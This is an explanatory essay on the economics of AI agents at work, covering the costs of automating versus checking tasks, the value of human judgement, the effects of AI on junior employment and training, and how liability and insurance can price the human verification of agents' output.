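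METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside estimate of overall progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If the same number of people had achieved this, each unit of progress would have taken about half as much human effort as before. But METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress on clearly defined tasks may also be weak evidence about research where nobody is sure what the goal should be.

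The purchasing department could measure its own case better by having the analyst record the hours spent on each job. If effort fell as it did in Liang's 30% example, the six hours would become about two and a half, most of them spent on specification. The head of purchasing might then ask for more suppliers. If each one took as much human effort as before, about 93 would fill the six hours again. The analyst could probably handle more than 93 because many of the definitions would already be settled, unless the extra suppliers made a different component and raised new questions.

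## What is the remaining human work worth, and who will be able to do it?

If better agents cut the analyst's six hours to two and a half, each remaining hour could become more valuable, or the company might no longer need an analyst. Economists who study the question mostly agree that carrying out tasks will become cheap, but they disagree about what will stay scarce. Catalini and colleagues argue that the ability to check work will.

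Their model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate a task is

difficulty ÷ (computing power × knowledge),

where knowledge includes a firm's private data as well as what is public. The cost to verify the result is

wage × delay before errors show ÷ expertise,

where expertise is the experience the checker has built up. A firm gives a task to agents if automating it costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result if verifying it costs less than its verification budget, which is the most it would pay for safety. The two tests divide tasks into four zones, shown here with examples from purchasing:

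| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cost less than people | Safe industrial zone: converting supplier prices into euros | Runaway risk zone: predicting whether a supplier will still be in business in three years |
| People cost less than agents | Human artisan zone: fitting a sample part to a machine at the plant | Pure tacit zone: winning a supplier's trust so that it helps out in a shortage |

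The verifiable share is the share of tasks that pass both tests. The measurability gap is the share that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be misleading. Suppose 50% of tasks are in the safe zone, 20% in the runaway zone, 20% in the artisan zone and 10% in the tacit zone. Agents can affordably do 70% of tasks and people can afford to check 70%, so the gap is zero, even though the 20% of tasks in the runaway zone are cheap to automate and too expensive to check.

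More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top, and a loss of expertise moves them from left to right. Catalini and colleagues expect both to happen, which would enlarge the runaway zone.

The paper's formula makes checking a three-year prediction thousands of times as expensive as checking something that fails within an hour, even if reading the evidence takes equally long. The paper justifies this on the grounds that whoever approves the prediction carries the risk until the outcome is known. That makes sense for ranking tasks, but a company can't use the formula to decide what to pay for a check. The paper explains how unchecked work could spread, but it doesn't estimate how many tasks fall in each zone, so it doesn't show how far unchecked work has spread.

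Hiring a better expert doesn't always make checking cheaper. If someone with four times the expertise earns eight times the wage, the check costs twice as much.

### Who pays when nobody checks

Suppose an unchecked risk rating has a 2% chance of causing a €50,000 loss, which is €1,000 on average. An expert charges €600 to check a rating and catches 80% of the bad ones, which prevents an average of €800 in losses per rating. A company that bears the whole loss gains €200 by checking. But if half the loss falls on others, such as customers whose orders arrive late, the company would spend €600 to save itself €400. It therefore skips the check, which leaves the company and the others €200 worse off in total.

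Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Trojan Horse" externality for agents' work that nobody has checked and that departs from what people wanted. If agents do 1,000 hours of work, 30% of it goes unchecked and 10% of the unchecked work departs from what people wanted, the externality is 30 hours of work. Even 30 hours can matter, because the work looks normal until its errors show, and by then other people may have built on it.

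Competition gives firms more reason to skip checks. If buyers can't tell a checked report from an unchecked one, they won't pay extra for the check, and a firm that skips it can charge less. Firms also benefit from one another's checking, for example through better tools and knowledge of what goes wrong, so each has a reason to leave the checking to others.

But firms sometimes skip checks that would have served their own interests. One of the paper's examples is Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model systematically overvalued homes. Zillow bore much of that risk itself. Making companies pay for harm to others would do little to prevent a mistake like this, because Zillow already had a strong reason to avoid it.

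### The value of judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, expect human judgement to become more valuable as AI improves. They distinguish between opportunity judgement, the ability to see that something could be better, and payoff judgement, the ability to know what to do in a given situation, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a diagnosis.

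In their simplest model, a person keeps improving a piece of work until they can't see anything else to improve. If *γ* is the chance of spotting another improvement each time and *M* is the net gain from making one, the expected value is

*γM* ÷ (1 − *γ*).

Suppose one analyst has a 50% chance of spotting the next improvement and another has an 80% chance. On average, the first makes one improvement and the second makes four. If each improvement is worth €100, the better analyst produces €300 more. If AI makes the changes easier and doubles the gain from each, the difference rises to €600. Opportunity judgement therefore always becomes more valuable when the tool improves. Payoff judgement usually does too, unless the tool leads people to reduce their effort so much that the results get worse.

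AI also replaces some of the skill needed to carry out work, which can narrow the gaps between workers at first. In one study that Agrawal and colleagues cite, newer and less productive call-centre staff gained the most from AI suggestions. Differences in judgement could widen the gaps again later, but there is less evidence of that so far. In a student debating competition, an AI tool helped weaker debaters to be clearer and stronger ones to be more credible and refute their opponents.

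To automate a whole job, someone has to build the judgement into the system beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that some of it is lost, and they call this loss the "flexibility gap". If the automated system has a 72% chance of spotting the next improvement instead of 80%, it makes 2.6 improvements on average instead of 4. Losing 10% of the judgement reduces the value by 36%, because the process ends at the first missed improvement. They conclude that better tools could make full automation less likely, because such tools increase the value of the judgement that automation would lose.

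This conclusion depends on improving the person's tool but not the automated system. If both improve equally, the automated system still produces 64% of the value, and the result depends on the size of the flexibility gap. If the loss of judgement falls from 10% to 1%, the system produces 95% of the value, and many firms would give up the other 5% to save a salary.

### Paying people to handle exceptions

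A third group of models explains pay by who handles the problems others can't solve. In these knowledge hierarchies, which the economist Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to a "solver" who knows more.

Suppose workers can solve 80% of problems and pass the rest to a solver, who spends a tenth as long on each question as a worker spends on a problem. One solver can then support 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50, workers. If a solved problem is worth €100, a worker alone produces an average of €80 per problem. A solver who can handle 95% of problems adds €15 per problem, or €750 when each of the 50 workers takes on one problem. A solver who can handle 99% adds €950. The extra four percentage points of knowledge are therefore worth €200 to a solver supporting 50 workers, compared with €4 per problem to someone working alone.

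*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to this model. Some agents can only give advice, as "co-pilots", while autonomous agents can also work on problems themselves, as "co-workers". Advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, because they had the most questions they couldn't answer. According to Ide's summary of the results in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), autonomous agents mainly benefit the most knowledgeable people. Intuitively, these people gain more workers whose exceptions they can handle.

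Even experts may gain less as agents improve. Suppose agents solve 97% of problems and cost as much to use as they could earn working alone. A person who can handle 95% of problems adds nothing. Someone who can handle 99% can support 333 agents but adds only €2 per problem, or €667 in total. That total was €950 when the workers could solve 80%. If competition between AI companies pushes the price of agents well below what they could earn alone, the people who use them will keep more of the gain.

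The basic model also assumes that workers know when they are stuck, but agents often don't. A checker therefore has to look for mistakes that nobody has reported. With hundreds of agents, this is harder than answering their questions.

### Can AI learn to check and to judge?

Catalini and colleagues disagree with Agrawal and colleagues mainly about which human contribution machines will take over. Catalini and colleagues expect agents to acquire much of the judgement and leave people with the checking.

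Their view of checking depends partly on a definition. They count checking as human work only while nobody can measure what the check looks for, and as execution once an automated test can do it. Machines therefore can't take over human checking in this model, but the amount left for people could become very small. AI reviewers make that more likely when their errors differ from those of the agents they review, but today they often don't.

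The other dispute is whether machines can learn judgement from data. Agrawal and colleagues treat the flexibility gap as given, while Catalini and colleagues expect it to shrink because experts' corrections become training data. They call this the "codifier's curse". Refusing to record such corrections would protect an expert only briefly, because another expert could sell the same knowledge.

Recurring judgements, such as counting import duty in the price, seem easy to learn in this way. OpenAI's researchers have credited their coding agent with helping to produce key insights for a new model, so agents could probably learn opportunity judgement too. But the company's records can't contain a preference that nobody has formed yet, such as how much more the company would pay to avoid a port that closed this morning. An agent might predict the amount, but someone with authority over the budget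 would still have to accept it.

The value of human judgement also depends on how many agents a person oversees. Agrawal and colleagues' basic model has one person using a tool, but Catalini and colleagues point out that someone who can judge one agent's output may not have time to judge the output of a hundred. Even if the analyst's judgement stays better than any machine's, it adds value only to the profiles the analyst has time to consider.

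### Where the next checkers will come from

People learn to judge a supplier's accounts partly by reading a lot of accounts, which is work that agents now do. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "missing junior loop", in which automating junior work removes the training of the people who would later check the agents. In the simplest version of their model, a person's expertise settles at

hours of practice per year ÷ share of expertise that fades per year.

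If 10% of experience fades each year, 1,000 hours of practice a year maintain the equivalent of 10,000 hours of experience. If practice falls to 400 hours a year, experience gradually falls to 4,000 hours. At the same wage, checking then costs two and a half times as much.

Junior employment has fallen in some of the jobs where AI is most useful. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came mostly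 from firms hiring fewer young people rather than losing more of them, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on government records, reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed industries and states. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to monetary policy. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce it is measured against had shrunk.

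*Looking for the Ladder*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, suggests that ageing could also explain part of the pattern. People leave the youngest group when they turn 26, and only new hires can replace them, whereas older groups also gain people from the group below. A general cut in hiring therefore shrinks the youngest group most. Job adverts for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) also found little sign in American job adverts of a separate fall in demand due to AI.

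Unemployment figures also look less worrying. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change this result.

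These findings are compatible, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer may find other work and never be unemployed. The payroll figures matter more than unemployment for the supply of future checkers, because they show whether young people are getting experience in the exposed occupations. Fewer are getting it, whatever the cause, although a slump caused by interest rates would probably end sooner than one caused by AI.

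None of these studies measures whether the lost jobs will lead to a shortage of experts. It is too early to know, since someone who missed out on a first job at 22 in early 2023 is only about 26. The claim that junior work is necessary training is plausible, but employment figures alone can't test it.

They could also miss a loss of training that leaves the number of jobs unchanged. In Ide's model, beginners learn by working alongside experts, and what they learn depends on how good the expert is. Suppose a leading firm that needed four juniors now needs only two, and the other two find jobs at a weaker firm. Employment is the same, but two people learn from worse teachers and later pass on less to their own juniors. They can't pay the better firm to train them, because wages can't fall below zero and banks won't lend against skills they can't repossess. Automation can also increase training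 if it lets the best experts supervise more projects and therefore take on more juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of training better, but nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors went.

Companies can replace some of the lost practice. A junior buyer could rate suppliers from five years ago using only the documents available then, and learn the same afternoon which ones had since failed. Catalini and colleagues recommend such simulated practice, though they warn that it can teach people only what is already known. The analyst could also have a junior research three of the forty suppliers by hand. This would take time, but the junior would learn where the figures come from, and the analyst would get an independent check on three of the agents' profiles.

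### Does leading people help with leading agents?

Many good managers may already have some of the skills needed to manage agents. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had people lead groups of AI agents and groups of humans. Each group member had different pieces of the information needed to solve a problem, and the leader had to find out what everyone knew. The study had 249 participants, according to AEI's *Measuring and Building Human Leadership in an AI World* (2025).

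Weidmann and colleagues repeatedly assigned leaders to new human groups at random, which let them separate a leader's effect from that of having good followers. They report a correlation of 0.81 between how well people led AI agents and how much they improved the human groups. Successful leaders of AI agents and of humans asked more questions and had more back-and-forth in their conversations.

This is good evidence that a company could use AI agents to help identify people who would lead human teams well, but weaker evidence about who would do the analyst's job well. The agents in the experiment acted like colleagues in a discussion, whereas the analyst has to write a specification, decide which of forty profiles to open and notice when a polished one is wrong. Asking good questions would help with some of that, such as finding out why one agent rated a supplier's risk as high. But a good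 discussion leader may know too little about accounting to recognise a bad answer. The correlation also doesn't show that practice with agents makes anyone a better leader.

### Somebody has to answer for the result

Some human work will remain because the law needs a person or company to hold responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

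The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too readily, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

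The supplier report would probably not count as high-risk, because it assesses companies as suppliers and makes no decisions about individuals. Where the duty does apply, it guarantees that somebody has the job but not that they can do it well. The Act sets no minimum time per decision, so an employer could give one competent person far more cases than anyone could examine, and that person would mainly be there to take the blame.

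Liability can make checking more valuable without prescribing how to do it, because a company that has to pay for the harm its agents cause will budget more for verification. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by selling results with a promise to pay if the results are wrong, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Insurance of this kind has begun to appear. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that covers certain losses when a company's AI tool performs badly.

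Insurance can put a price on the analyst's work. The rating in the earlier example has a 2% chance of causing a €50,000 loss. If the company is liable for all of it and an insurer charges 20% more than the average loss, insuring an unchecked rating costs €1,200. If an expert catches 80% of bad ratings, insuring a checked one costs €240, so the check is worth €960 to the company. The company can see that value in the premium without waiting three years to find out whether the supplier survives.

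The insurer can offer that discount only if it knows how often the expert is right, and so far there are few records of how well people check agents. It also has to worry about many clients using the same AI model. If 1,000 clients each have a 2% chance of a loss and their errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims. If one model misreads the same kind of accounts for all of them, hundreds may claim at once. Insurers may therefore require a human check even when a model's average error rate is low, as long as people make different mistakes from the model.

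Catalini and colleagues expect the best-paid checkers to gather in a few large firms that can afford to cover big losses. An analyst at a manufacturing company can't promise to cover such losses, but the ratings the purchasing department saves can become a record of how often the analyst was right.
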